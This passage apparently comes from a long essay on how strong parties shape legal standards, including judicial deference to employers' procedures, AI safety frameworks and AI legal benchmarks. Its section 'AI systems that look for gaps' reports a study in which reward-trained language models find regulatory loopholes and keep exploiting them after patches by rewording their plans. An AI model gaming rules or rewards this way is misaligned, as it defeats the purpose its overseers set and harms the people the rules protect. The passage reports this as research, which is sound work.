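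Krieger and colleagues then used the same opinions to study who won. Employees won at least something in 43% of them. The main estimates adjust for the type of claim, the stage of the case and the plaintiff's characteristics. The table uses these estimates to show the chances of winning for an employee who would otherwise have had a 43% chance of winning at least something.

| How the judge treated one procedure | Effect on the employee's odds | Employee's chance of winning something |
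|---|---|---|
| Deferred to it | Down 67% | 20% |
| Examined it and found it adequate | Down 70% | 19% |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | Up about 69-fold | 98% |

An unexamined procedure therefore helped the employer almost as much as one the judge had found adequate. The average opinion contained 0.40 procedures that the judge deferred to without examining, 0.22 found adequate and 0.20 found inadequate. So judges examined only about half of the procedures they relied on or assessed, and found almost half of those inadequate. Judges may be more likely to examine procedures that already seem doubtful, so we can't assume that the unexamined ones were inadequate as often, but it would be surprising if nearly all of them were adequate.

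The association was stronger for liberal judges. Each procedure that a fairly liberal judge deferred to lowered the employee's estimated odds of winning by about 80%, compared with about half for a fairly conservative judge. Krieger and colleagues suggest that liberal judges may be more impressed by anything resembling due process. An employee who draws a sympathetic judge could therefore lose much of that advantage if the employer has enough formal procedures.

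In *Working Law*, Edelman added 164 similar decisions from 2004, 2009 and 2014 to see whether the pattern had lasted. *Paper Equality* (Verkeev 2019), a Russian review of the book, reports that she used them to show that it had. The sample is large enough to suggest that deference did not disappear after 1999, but too small to show whether it was still rising. With about 55 decisions a year, and deference in a third of them, chance alone could move the rate for a single year by 12 percentage points in either direction.

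### From the Civil Rights Act to a complaint procedure

The law on workplace harassment went through most of these stages, and the Supreme Court made employers' procedures part of the doctrine. The Civil Rights Act does not mention harassment, but in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Court held that a hostile working environment could be a form of sex discrimination. The bank argued that it was not liable because it had a grievance procedure that the employee had never used. The Court refused to treat this as an automatic defense, partly because the procedure apparently required her to complain first to the supervisor she was accusing.

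Employers kept adopting such procedures. Dobbin and Kalev (2020) report in *Harvard Business Review* that 75% of American companies had mandatory harassment training and 95% had harassment grievance procedures by 1997.

In 1998 the Supreme Court held in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* that an employer is normally liable when a supervisor harasses an employee. But if the harassment did not lead to a firing, a demotion or something similar, the employer can defend itself by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures or to avoid harm in some other way.

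The timing fits the theory, since nearly every company had a grievance procedure before the Court made it part of a defense. But the decisions also made employers liable by default and required them to prove the defense. Boca Raton lost its case because it had never distributed its harassment policy to the lifeguards, and the policy did not clearly let them bypass a supervisor who was harassing them. At that point, "reasonable care" still required a procedure that employees could use.

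Two years later, in *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a federal trial court in New York considered a policy that told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor. The plaintiff's supervisor was the man she accused. The policy also did not promise to protect employees from retaliation, and she testified that she and several coworkers had been afraid to complain. The court acknowledged the problem with reporting to the supervisor but ruled for the employer, because "any reasonable policy will do." An appeals court upheld the decision in 2001. It said that an employee's fear of complaining had to rest on evidence, such as evidence that the employer had ignored or punished earlier complaints.

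In the 1986 and 1998 cases, it counted against the employers that employees could not complain without going through the harasser. The same problem did not defeat the employer in *Leopold*. A standard drifting toward employers' own practices would produce this kind of change, but three cases cannot show how common it was. Krieger and colleagues chose *Leopold* as a stark example, and other courts may have been stricter.

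The requirement that employees use the procedure may matter more in practice. Anna-Maria Marshall, a sociologist, told Craig Chamberlain of the University of Illinois that these procedures usually depend on women being willing to complain in writing, and that many second-guess themselves before doing so. They may also have good reason to fear retaliation. According to Dobbin, nearly half of the people who bring discrimination complaints to the responsible federal agency say their employers retaliated against them. A court can therefore call an employee's silence unreasonable even when it was her safest choice.

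Dobbin goes further and says that judges may now ignore evidence of widespread harassment, look for a grievance procedure and "check the box." The opinions Edelman and her colleagues analyzed only partly support this claim. Most of them predate the 1998 decisions, and judges deferred more often in cases about an employer's intent than in harassment cases, where the Supreme Court had told them to consider procedures. Making a procedure an explicit part of the test may encourage lawyers to argue about the procedure's quality.

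Legislatures can also intervene. New York State changed its discrimination law in 2019 so that an employee's failure to complain internally no longer decides whether the employer is liable.

### Do the procedures deserve the credit?

Some procedures do reduce harm, and courts should not ignore them. *How workplace harassment programs fail* (Harvard Gazette, 2019) describes a study by Dobbin and Kalev that followed 805 companies over 32 years. Harassment is hard to measure because so few people report it, so Dobbin and Kalev looked at the number of women managers. Women often leave their jobs after being harassed, so they reasoned that this number should rise after a program that works. It rose after training that taught managers to notice trouble and intervene, but fell after grievance procedures and after training that told all employees which behavior was forbidden.

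This evidence is indirect, because women become managers or leave for many reasons, and a company may introduce a grievance procedure just as its problems are getting worse. Still, it suggests that the 1998 decisions gave legal weight to some measures that help and others that may be harmful. Krieger and colleagues similarly cite research finding that hiring and promotion goals helped women and minorities when someone held the employer to them, while diversity training and networking programs did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (Albiston 2019) leaves open the question of when symbolic measures might work.

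Courts also have practical reasons to give employers credit for a complaints process. A company that gets no legal benefit from a process has less reason to pay for one, and examining how well each process works would make every trial longer. But a court could limit credit to procedures that let employees bypass their supervisor and that someone has used without being punished, and both conditions are inexpensive to check.

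A harder objection to the study of who won is that employers may have deserved to win. An employer with a sound procedure and a true defense gives the judge good reason both to mention the procedure and to rule for the employer. The judge may also not have discussed whether the procedure was adequate because the employee's lawyer never questioned it.

Krieger and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether deference caused employers to win or whether judges who had already decided for the employer cited its procedures as support. They give several reasons to doubt that the second explanation accounts for the whole association between deference and employer wins. The association holds when they compare opinions by the same judge, and it is strongest among liberal judges. It also holds in 450 opinions on employers' motions to win before trial in cases about intent. Judges may not draw inferences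 in the employer's favor at that stage, so a judge who cited the employer's procedures to disguise a decision would be taking a risk.

Those replies address the judges' motives more than the strength of the cases. A scrupulous judge would still rule for the employer more often when the employer had the better case. A good test would be to remove every reference to procedures from the case files and ask experts to rate the remaining evidence. We could then see whether deference still predicted the result among cases the experts rated equally strong.

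Krieger and colleagues also argue that the direction of causation doesn't matter for the theory. If procedures and employer victories keep appearing together in published opinions, employers will conclude that the procedures protect them, whatever the judges' reasons were. They seem right about the effect on employers, and that effect is enough for the standard to drift toward employers' practices. But the pattern does not establish that employees lost cases they should have won.

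The last objection is that all of these opinions come from American employment law. Dobbin notes that other researchers have applied the theory to insider trading, prison rape and restaurant hygiene. He also describes the ethics codes that companies adopted after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, when consultants wrote generic codes that had no force and regulators endorsed them. These examples suggest that symbolic compliance is common, but finding out whether judges elsewhere defer to it as often requires reading their opinions.

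Ordinary negligence law gives some reason to expect less deference. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios for weather warnings. Tugboat companies did not generally supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. A missing radio or warehouse barrier is easy to see. Deference seems more likely where the adjudicator must judge something hidden, such as a manager's motives or the quality of a company's internal testing.

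### Checking a particular standard

We can use the three steps of reference, relevance and deference to check any standard that has enough written decisions. For the warehouse law, we would collect the opinions on "reasonable precautions," record what the judges wrote about manuals and training, and see whether the share of opinions in which the court never asks about results rises over time. A few other questions help to tell endogeneity from a court's sensible use of good practice.

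| Question | Suggests endogeneity | Suggests otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Which came first, the practice or the legal requirement? | Most organizations had the practice before any court or regulator approved it | A legislature or agency designed it |
| Why do people think the practice works? | Many organizations use it, and those who sell it recommend it | Someone has measured the harm with and without it |
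| What do decisions examine? | Whether the organization has the practice | How the organization used it in this case |
| What happens to an organization with good results and no such practice? | It loses | Its results count in its favor |

If an operator with very few injuries loses because it has no manual, while one with many injuries wins because it has one, the standard has become having a manual rather than taking the precautions the manual was supposed to represent.

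### AI companies' frameworks and compliance software

Outsiders also have trouble judging the quality of an AI company's safety testing, and the companies' own practices are already part of the law. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it would test for and how it would respond to them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within the next eight months. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and describe how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices. The state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

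The practice of publishing frameworks came before California's requirement. But the legislature adopted it openly, and publication lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. The risk is greater if someone sues a developer for negligence, because a court might take the existence of a published framework as proof of reasonable care, as some courts did with grievance procedures.

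Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, was closer to the harassment defense. It required "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that found and corrected a violation had a defense if it also followed a recognized risk management framework, such as the one from NIST, the federal standards agency.

In the European Union, outsiders had more control over the drafting. The EU's AI Act lets companies that make general-purpose AI models rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting about 1,000 participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The model companies also had their own workshops with the drafters. The code's safety chapter still leaves each company to define much of what counts as acceptable risk for its own models, so the companies supply some of the content.

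The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting technical standards for the systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. National standards organizations send the experts who do the drafting, many of whom work for companies. These company experts often know the technology best, but a consumer group may struggle to pay someone to attend years of meetings.

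Compliance software could take this further. O’Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, expect future AI systems to do much compliance work cheaply, including testing other AI systems, writing reports and watching for incidents. They consider whether a company that properly uses an approved system should get some legal credit for it, and mention several possibilities:

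- The regulator inspects the company less often or less invasively.
- In an enforcement action, the company benefits from a presumption of compliance that the regulator can rebut.
- Use of the system is conclusive evidence of reasonable care, so nobody can sue the company for negligence.

A rebuttable presumption and conclusive evidence would affect a standard very differently. Suppose our warehouse operator uses an approved AI system that watches the cameras and reports hazards. If using the system created a rebuttable presumption that the operator took reasonable precautions, and the presumption also applied in private lawsuits, an injured worker could still win by showing that the operator ignored the reports. If using the system were conclusive evidence, she could argue only that the operator had not adopted it properly. Courts would then rarely have reason to ask whether barriers were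 needed, and "reasonable precautions" would mean whatever the software checked for.

O'Keefe and Frazier attach conditions that address much of this worry. A company would lose its protection if it gave the system incomplete or misleading information or knowingly manipulated it. Regulators would have to be confident that the system produces the intended safety results in use. Judges often failed to ask the same question about grievance procedures, although a regulator with technical staff may be better able to answer it. Regulators would also have to keep checking, because a system that caught most hazards when they approved it may miss new ones a few years later.

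They also suggest approving such systems only if several vendors offer one, mainly to keep prices down. Competition would also help prevent a single vendor's choices about what to check from becoming the standard for a whole industry. But vendors compete for customers, who may prefer the system that finds the fewest problems. In AI regulation, the vendor may even be one of the regulated developers, because those developers have the most capable models.

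## Whether precise rules would resist a strong party better

Drift is a reason to worry about a standard, but it doesn't by itself justify replacing the standard with a rule. A warehouse operator that can influence what "reasonable precautions" means in court can also pay lawyers to find gaps in a list of required barriers, and can lobby over what goes on the list. Kaplow's cost comparison does little to show which form suits such an operator better. To find out, we have to compare how the same operator, with the same lawyers and money, would do under each.

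### Obeying the letter of a rule

*The Elusive Spirit of the Law*, a 1991 article by Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, describes the main weakness of rules, which is that they allow creative compliance, or obeying the letter of a law in a way that defeats its purpose. Its main example is company accounts. British companies in the 1980s had to include their subsidiaries' debts in the group's accounts, but the law defined a subsidiary by formal tests, such as whether the parent owned more than half of its equity shares. A company could hide a debt by placing it in a business that it controlled in practice but that met none of the tests. The accounts would then show the group owing less than it did, although nobody had broken the rule.

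The warehouse operator could similarly try to get around a rule that requires barriers wherever a "permanent walkway" runs beside a vehicle route. It could repaint its walkways in slightly different places every month and say that none is permanent. A court applying a "reasonable precautions" standard could disregard the repainting and ask whether workers were safe.

Creative compliance favors repeat players, much as playing for rules does, because they can use the result many times. If a scheme costs $200,000 in legal fees to design and saves $10,000 at each warehouse, an operator with 50 warehouses gains $300,000. An operator with five would lose $150,000, unless a law firm spread the design fee by selling the scheme to many small operators. The scheme may never lead to a court case, so researchers who study published decisions could miss it.

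The obvious remedy is to let courts look past a transaction's form to its purpose, which tax authorities have tried for decades with mixed success. The boundary they are policing is itself unclear. Cornut St-Pierre, in *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers*, notes that some people equate tax avoidance with ordinary planning and others with fraud. According to *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*, anti-abuse provisions are notoriously difficult to apply in common law countries whose tax statutes consist of detailed rules, but the tax system may lose public trust without them. McBarnet and Whelan also saw limits to the remedy, because companies ask what a broad principle requires and the guidance they receive gives them new details to work around.

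### When a principle can be more certain than a rule

People usually defend rules as more certain than standards. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that this holds for simple, stable conduct when little money is at stake. When the conduct is complex and changing, and powerful parties have a lot to gain, he thought principles (standards, in the sense used here) could be more certain.

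He reasons that the law becomes less certain as precise rules accumulate. When legislators close one gap with a new rule, that rule leaves gaps of its own. Two rules may also conflict, so a well-advised party can choose which one to invoke. Eventually the law consists of thousands of precise provisions, each clear by itself, and hardly anyone can predict how they will apply to the next scheme. Under a plain ban on sham transactions, everyone would at least know that the scheme was risky.

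The best evidence comes from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards for them, which required, for example, that staff respect residents' dignity and that the home have a "homelike environment". American inspectors, who used far more detailed guidelines and protocols, thought these standards looked unenforceable. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, admit they had thought so too. They sent an experienced nurse into 50 Australian homes at the same time as the government's inspectors. The nurse and the inspectors independently rated each home on every standard.

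They gave the same rating, out of three possible ratings, on the "homelike environment" standard in 88% of homes. The reliability of the total scores was 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Homes often failed, so the agreement didn't come simply from passing every home. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concluded that the Australian ratings were much more reliable than the American ones. One plausible explanation is that an inspector can keep 31 aims in mind but has to choose among hundreds of detailed requirements.

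This is good evidence that vague words need not produce erratic decisions, but weaker evidence that they resist a strong party. Ratings can be consistent and still wrong. Braithwaite and Braithwaite give the example of a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long. If every inspector had gradually accepted the industry's idea of dignity, the reliability score would have been just as high. The study also measured agreement only within each state, and the researchers suspected serious inconsistency between states.

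The setting was also unusually cooperative. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards together, and after the 1987 reforms private interests rarely went to court or lobbied for more formal laws. Braithwaite and Braithwaite warn that without this kind of community, standards lead to "unchecked domination". The warehouse claimants, who each appear once and never meet, have no such community unless a union or an advocacy group provides it.

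### How bright lines protect the person who decides

A strong party can also influence the adjudicator directly. In *Legal Origins*, the economists Glaeser and Shleifer start from the problem that powerful people bribe or threaten whoever decides their cases. They mention a Russian judge who jailed a powerful executive in the 1990s. Her husband was then assassinated, and the executive soon went free.

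A bright-line rule, meaning one whose breach is easy to verify, makes such pressure less useful. Under a ban on "dangerous driving", a superior cannot tell whether a judge who acquitted a driver was honest. Under a speed limit, the superior can reward or punish the judge knowing only whether the driver exceeded the limit and whether the judge convicted. The US Forest Service used the same method with its rangers, who worked nearly alone in remote places where logging companies pressed them for favorable decisions. It gave them extremely detailed manuals.

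But a bright line is crude. Suppose each warehouse accident has a score from −10 to 10, with every score equally common, and the operator ought to be liable whenever the score is above zero. A simple rule about barriers imposes liability only above 3. An adjudicator applying a "reasonable precautions" standard under pressure from the operator excuses everything below 5, so the rule makes fewer errors. If weaker pressure led the adjudicator to excuse only the cases below 2, the standard would make fewer. Glaeser and Shleifer prove more generally that bright lines are the better choice above some level of pressure, and that this level is higher when the rule is less accurate.

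Their model is about bribes and threats, but part of it also applies to persuasion. If the operator's lawyers convince a trial judge that a warehouse without barriers was reasonable, an appeals court sees a well-argued opinion that might be right. If a rule requires barriers, the appeals court can see that the judge was wrong, however good the argument was. So the side that argues better can win on more questions under a standard than under a rule. In Marvell's ratings of briefs, the side with the better argument usually won, which suggests that this advantage matters at least when the gap between the lawyers is large.

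Precise rules give incomplete protection, because someone still has to decide what the facts are. When English law required hanging for theft of goods worth more than one shilling, juries that thought the penalty too harsh valued the goods at less. An operator with better experts could likewise dispute whether a row of posts is a "barrier".

Glaeser and Shleifer also accept McBarnet and Whelan's objection in one important area, the policing of company insiders who take money from investors. Bright-line rules work badly there because insiders keep inventing methods that fall between the rules, and become more inventive as the sums grow. A bad government can also use the control that bright-line rules provide to make judges serve its own ends. Such a rule protects judges from a strong party only if whoever writes and supervises it is also independent of that party.

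Glaeser and Shleifer built this model to explain why the French and English legal systems diverged in the Middle Ages. *Legal origin?* (Klerman and Mahoney 2007) re-examines that history, but the argument about verification doesn't depend on which account of the twelfth century is right.

### Narrow rules and broad rules

A party that wants a favorable rule usually has to influence the people who write it. Lempert thought the "haves" had changed the law more through legislatures than through litigation, so replacing a standard with a rule could move the dispute to a forum that favors the stronger party. The size of that advantage may depend on how many activities the rule covers.

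*General and Specific Legal Rules* (Mahoney and Sanchirico 2004) compares a lawmaker who writes a separate rule for each activity with one who must write a single rule for all of them. The lawmaker in the model knows little and believes what lobbyists say. Suppose that in each activity, an extra dollar's worth of safety costs the person doing the activity 60 cents, while everyone shares the benefit equally.

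When each activity has its own rule, each person pays the full 60 cents for extra care in their own activity but gets only a tiny share of the dollar of benefit, so they lobby for a laxer rule. Nobody else gains enough from that one rule to lobby against the change, so every rule ends up too lax, even though the extra safety is worth more than it costs. Under a single rule for all the activities, each person still pays 60 cents but gets a dollar's worth of benefit from everyone's extra care, and so prefers a stricter rule.

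A single rule fits badly if activities differ a lot. Let *m* be the average cost of a dollar's worth of safety and *v* the variance of that cost across activities. When there are many activities, Mahoney and Sanchirico find that the single rule's advantage per activity is approximately

*m*(1 − *m*) − *v*

With an average cost of $0.60 and a standard deviation of $0.20, the formula gives 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20, so the single rule is better. If the standard deviation is $0.60, the result is 0.24 − 0.36 = −0.12, and separate rules are better despite the lobbying. The formula leaves out the cost of lobbying, which is lower under a single rule.

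The result depends on each lobbyist benefiting from other people's care, as drivers do from a general speed limit. A warehouse company, however, gains little when a builder buys safer scaffolding. Under a single rule for all workplaces, both might lobby for less safety, so the breadth of the rule would give the warehouse company allies. Even in the model, only the people with the strongest interest in either direction lobby over the single rule.

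A broad standard may not offer the same protection as a broad rule, even though "reasonable care" covers everything. Mahoney and Sanchirico acknowledge that judges may in effect create different rules for different situations when they interpret "reasonable care", and that litigants who expect this will invest in litigation much as they would in lobbying. Precedent can therefore turn one broad standard into many narrow rules, with the party that has the most at stake paying for the argument each time. For example, a decision on what "reasonable precautions" means for vehicles that stop by themselves matters mainly to the warehouse operators who use them, although the standard applies to every warehouse.

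### Hiding how little the state can enforce

Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that people can obey standards more than rules when the state can't afford to enforce its laws, even though rules are normally cheaper to enforce. An agency that ignores an obvious breach of a rule shows everyone that it is weak. When it takes no action under a standard, companies may not be able to tell whether it is weak or thought the conduct acceptable, so they may go on complying.

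Suppose the operator initially thinks the safety agency is equally likely to have or lack the money to enforce the law. If a rule required a barrier, an agency with money would always act when one was missing. So if a single inspection finds no barrier and the agency does nothing, the operator can conclude that it lacks the money. If the law instead required "reasonable precautions", an agency with money might object to the same warehouse only 40% of the time. After one inspection without any action, the operator should still put the chance that the agency can enforce the law at 37.5%.

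After five such inspections the chance is about 7%. An operator with 50 warehouses will reach five inspections quickly, while a firm with one warehouse may wait years for its next. The figures are invented, but they suggest that the uncertainty has the strongest effect on small firms and fades soonest for the repeat player. This matters less if private claimants also enforce the law, because the operator then has to predict their actions too.

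Almendares and Gilbert describe compliance with a standard, which is separate from the standard's meaning. Operators might take more care under the standard for years while the few published decisions steadily shift its meaning in their favor. The standard would then be working better than it appeared to from the case law, at least until operators read the decisions and saw that they could take less care.

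### AI systems that look for gaps

Creative compliance used to require expensive lawyers. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether AI models would find gaps in regulations only because their training rewarded good results. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory environments. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed later amendments that had closed known loopholes. They planted loopholes in another 20, then rewrote those as regulations in fictional worlds to make the last 20.

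In each environment, a model read the regulation and a description of what would earn a high score, then wrote a plan. It was not told to look for loopholes. A second model identified the plan's actions and worked out how well they would score. Training then rewarded the plans that scored best without breaking the existing rules. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a new rule, called a patch, to close it, and the model tried again.

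A judge model counted the loopholes by comparing each plan with the amendments the researchers had removed and checking whether the plan used a gap that an amendment had closed. Its results matched those of human reviewers on 93 of 100 sample comparisons. The trained model rediscovered an average of 61.25% of the known loopholes in the 32 real regulations and about 52% in each of the other two sets.

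In one of the real cases, the model had to find the cheapest way to get a traveler to a destination. It suggested buying a ticket with a connection at the real destination, skipping the last flight, bringing only carry-on luggage, and leaving the frequent flyer number off the booking. Its plan matched nine of the ten changes that airlines or regulators had made.

The training accounts for only part of this. Without it, the same model found 53.75% of the loopholes in the real regulations in the same number of attempts, and it did better than the trained version on the fictional ones. The loopholes in the real regulations were also well documented, so the model may have read about some of them. This hardly matters to the operator, since a cheap model that recalls every published loophole is useful too. Liu and colleagues tested only models whose weights anyone can download, and the main one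 had 30 billion parameters, so the figures may understate what the strongest models can find.

Liu and colleagues ran five of the real regulations for 100 rounds instead of ten, and the model kept finding loopholes throughout, despite the patches. The highest scores mostly came early. Later plans often kept the old trick and changed the wording to fit the new rule, because many patches prohibited a visible sign of the exploit but not the underlying mechanism. McBarnet and Whelan's account of companies and their advisers would lead one to expect the same pattern.

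In an environment based on American drug patents, the model's discoveries roughly followed the real history. The model first found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then the tactic of paying a competitor to delay a cheaper drug. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that settlements involving such payments could violate antitrust law. Antitrust law is largely made of broad standards, so here a standard covered a gap in a detailed statute.

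SocioHack tests whether a model can find gaps in written rules, so it cannot show whether standards would do better in general. In its simulation, no opponent argues that a plan defeats the regulation's purpose, and no adjudicator considers whether it does. A model that is good at finding loopholes may also be good at persuading a judge that a loophole is reasonable, in which case it could exploit standards too.

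To test this fairly, we would write each regulation both as precise rules and as a vague standard, and give one side the better AI. An adjudicator would decide a long series of disputes, treating its earlier decisions as precedent, while the weaker side argued back. We could then measure how far the results under each version moved from the regulation's original purpose.

### Which form is more exposed

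Until someone runs that test, the choice depends on the particular law. For barriers in our warehouse, a rule looks safer. An inspector can see whether a barrier is there, the technology is old, and under a standard the operator would gain a good deal from years of argument about what is reasonable. For the software that routes vehicles around workers, a rule would probably be out of date before the first inspection, and the operator's engineers would know how to satisfy it without making anyone safer. A standard is better there, provided someone on the workers' side can afford to argue about it.

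| Condition | More exposed form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct is complex and changes quickly, and large sums depend on where the boundary lies | Rule | A well-funded party can keep redesigning what it does to stay just outside the words |
| The legislature or agency is slow to amend the law | Rule | Each gap stays open for years after someone finds it |
| The strong party supplies most of the lawmaker's information | Rule, especially a narrow one | Nobody else has enough at stake in that one rule to lobby over it |
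| The agency often fails to enforce the law | Rule | Everyone can see the unpunished breaches |
| The strong party can threaten, reward or befriend adjudicators | Standard | A superior cannot easily tell a biased decision from an honest one |
| One side argues much better than the other | Standard | More of the outcome depends on argument |
| The strong party can settle the cases it expects to lose | Standard | More of the law's content comes from the cases that remain |
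| No union, advocacy group or specialized law firm represents the weaker side over time | Standard | Nobody on that side has a reason to pay for a better precedent |
| A simple measurement captures most of the harm | Standard | A rule would lose little accuracy and leave less to argue about |

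## How to estimate what superhuman legal reasoning would change

We can estimate what superhuman legal reasoning would change by dividing a repeat player's advantage into parts and asking which of them an AI could supply. An AI could give an injured worker better arguments than any human lawyer could, but the worker would still lack the warehouse operator's camera footage, its records of what it paid on earlier claims, and the money that lets it wait.

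### Which advantages legal reasoning supplies

| Part of the advantage | Does legal reasoning supply it? | In the warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per argument | Yes, if the AI is cheap to run | Either side can research a point for a few dollars |
| Quality of argument | Yes | The better AI finds the reading of "reasonable precautions" that a judge is most likely to accept |
| Prediction of outcomes | Partly | An AI can study every published opinion, but not the confidential settlements |
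| Private data on past claims | No | Only the operator and its insurer know what earlier claimants accepted |
| Control of the factual record | Mostly no | An AI can tell the worker to ask for the footage, but the operator chose where to put the cameras |
| Patience | No | The operator can wait three years for a trial, while the worker has rent to pay |

If both sides had the same superhuman AI, the first two advantages would mostly disappear, and most of the operator's remaining advantage would come from the last three. If only the operator had the AI, the first two would grow and the operator would keep the others.

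Prediction is harder to classify because it depends on records as well as reasoning, and the public records are poor. *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* (2023) describes a study that counted one Texas judge's opinions on motions for summary judgment in patent cases. The count ranged from nine to 32, depending on the legal research product used. An AI that had only nine of those opinions could mispredict her rulings even if its reasoning were perfect.

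### What AI systems can do in legal work now

AI systems do best when somebody has already turned the problem into a clear legal question. LegalBench is a collection of legal reasoning tasks of this kind. The best model scored 88.6% on it as of October 1, 2026, according to the *LegalBench* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then graded answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI's answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The professors also flagged the AI's answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than their colleagues' answers, according to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*.

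Legal research is harder, because the model has to find the law as well as apply it. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions written by practicing American attorneys, with tools to search the web and court opinions. An answer passed only if it met every requirement the attorneys had listed and cited real authorities that supported it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions, although it earned 85.4% of the available partial credit. Without the search tools, it passed on only 8.7%.

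No lawyers took the test, so the 42.9% figure does not show that the model is worse than a lawyer. If mistakes were independent, a lawyer who got each of nine points right 91% of the time would also give a perfect answer only about 43% of the time.

Across all the models, the pass rate was also lower on questions that required reconciling several or conflicting authorities, at 20.4% compared with 29.9% on the others. This matters for standards because anyone arguing about "reasonable precautions" has to explain away the decisions that point the other way. Drozdov and colleagues tested only questions with objective answers, which leaves out much of what lawyers do when the meaning of a standard is still open.

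All of those models came out between February and June 2026, and newer ones are better at many tasks. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, updated on October 28, 2026, includes some of the newer models. Claude Fable 5.1 met 75.4% of the experts' criteria on average but gave a fully correct answer to only 26.3% of the questions. Every model was better at explaining general rules than at working out what they meant for the person asking. The models met only 7.3% of the criteria involving policies from 2025 and 2026, compared with 64.0% for established law. Web search helped, but the best model with search still met only 43.1% of the criteria on recent rules.

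There is less evidence from real courtrooms. Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026) reports a claim that an AI law firm had beaten a traditionally represented opponent at trial for the first time anywhere. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) says its regulator had approved the firm a year earlier. We can't tell from one victory whether the firm argued well or chose a good case.

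These results suggest that AI is already better than experts at some legal tasks but still unreliable at others, and that spending more does not always get better legal work. In the research test, the most expensive model cost $7.34 a question and passed on 40.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 did better for $2.97. MiniMax-M3 passed on 29.8% for 36 cents a question, and an injured worker could afford any of the three.

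But a party with more money can combine the answers of several models. In the immigration test, the 25 models together met about 93% of the criteria, far more than the best one did alone. The operator could run all of them and pay a specialist to pick out the correct parts of each answer. The worker could afford the models but probably not the specialist.

### Why legal technology might favor repeat players

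Engstrom and Engstrom argued in 2023 that legal technology would help repeat players more than their opponents, at least in the near to medium term. Their main reasons were that repeat players have confidential data about past settlements and can afford the technical skill to use it.

Apart from the insurers' claims software, their main example is the tools that Walmart developed with a law firm and a technology company, LegalMation. The tools reportedly draft routine court papers and predict how a case will end and what it will cost to fight. LegalMation says that one large firm used its software in 5,000 employment disputes and cut early drafting from 6–8 hours per case to less than one.

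The predictions depend partly on who represents the plaintiff, so a company could choose which cases to litigate based on the plaintiff's lawyer as well as the strength of the claim. Many of the resulting precedents would come from cases in which nobody had made the best argument for the plaintiff.

Damages could fall in a similar way. Courts in many American states judge whether an award is reasonable by comparing it with past awards for similar injuries. If mostly weak claims reach judgment, those awards will be low, and judges will use them to limit later ones.

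Engstrom and Engstrom were less certain about software that searches a company's documents for relevant material before trial. The software makes the search much cheaper, but who benefits depends on the judge. The claimant learns more about what happened if the judge lets her ask for more documents; otherwise, the company keeps the savings and can bargain from a stronger position.

They also acknowledged that a company with private information sometimes gains by sharing it, because that can persuade a claimant to settle. Their evidence on insurers is mixed. Critics accused some insurers of adjusting the claims software to produce low offers, but when New York's regulator announced a $10 million settlement with Allstate in 2010, it said the investigation had found no systemic underpayment.

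The chapter appeared about two months after the release of ChatGPT, and the argument about technical skill now looks much weaker. Anyone can use a model to draft a complaint and look up cases, and law firms no longer need their own engineers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a version of its GPT-6 Astra model for legal work. *Introducing Astra for Law* (OpenAI, 2026) says the legal technology companies Harvey and Legora will be able to build on it.

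The argument about data has held up better. However well a general-purpose model reasons, it has no access to Allstate's confidential settlements. Large claimants' firms can collect their own data, and the injury firm Morgan & Morgan already uses information from past settlements to prepare new cases. But a worker whose lawyer handles a few warehouse claims a year still has no reliable way to find out what her claim is worth.

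Cheap AI could also undermine an insurers' strategy that Engstrom and Engstrom describe. The consulting firm McKinsey advised Allstate to "win by exploiting the economics of the practice of law." The median jury award in a car accident case was about $17,000 in 2005, which left a claimant's lawyer with a fee of about $5,500. Few lawyers would prepare a trial for that, so insurers could make low offers without much risk. If AI did most of the preparation for a few hundred dollars, the same fee might be enough, and a claimant's threat to refuse a low offer and go to trial would be more believable.

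The savings might not reach individuals. Armour and Sako report in *Lawtech* that services to individuals and small clients fell from 29% of American lawyers' revenue in 2007 to 24% in 2012. Britain changed its law in 2007 to let non-lawyers own law firms, partly to make legal help more affordable, but the market for individuals and small clients kept shrinking there too.

### What happens when people sue without a lawyer

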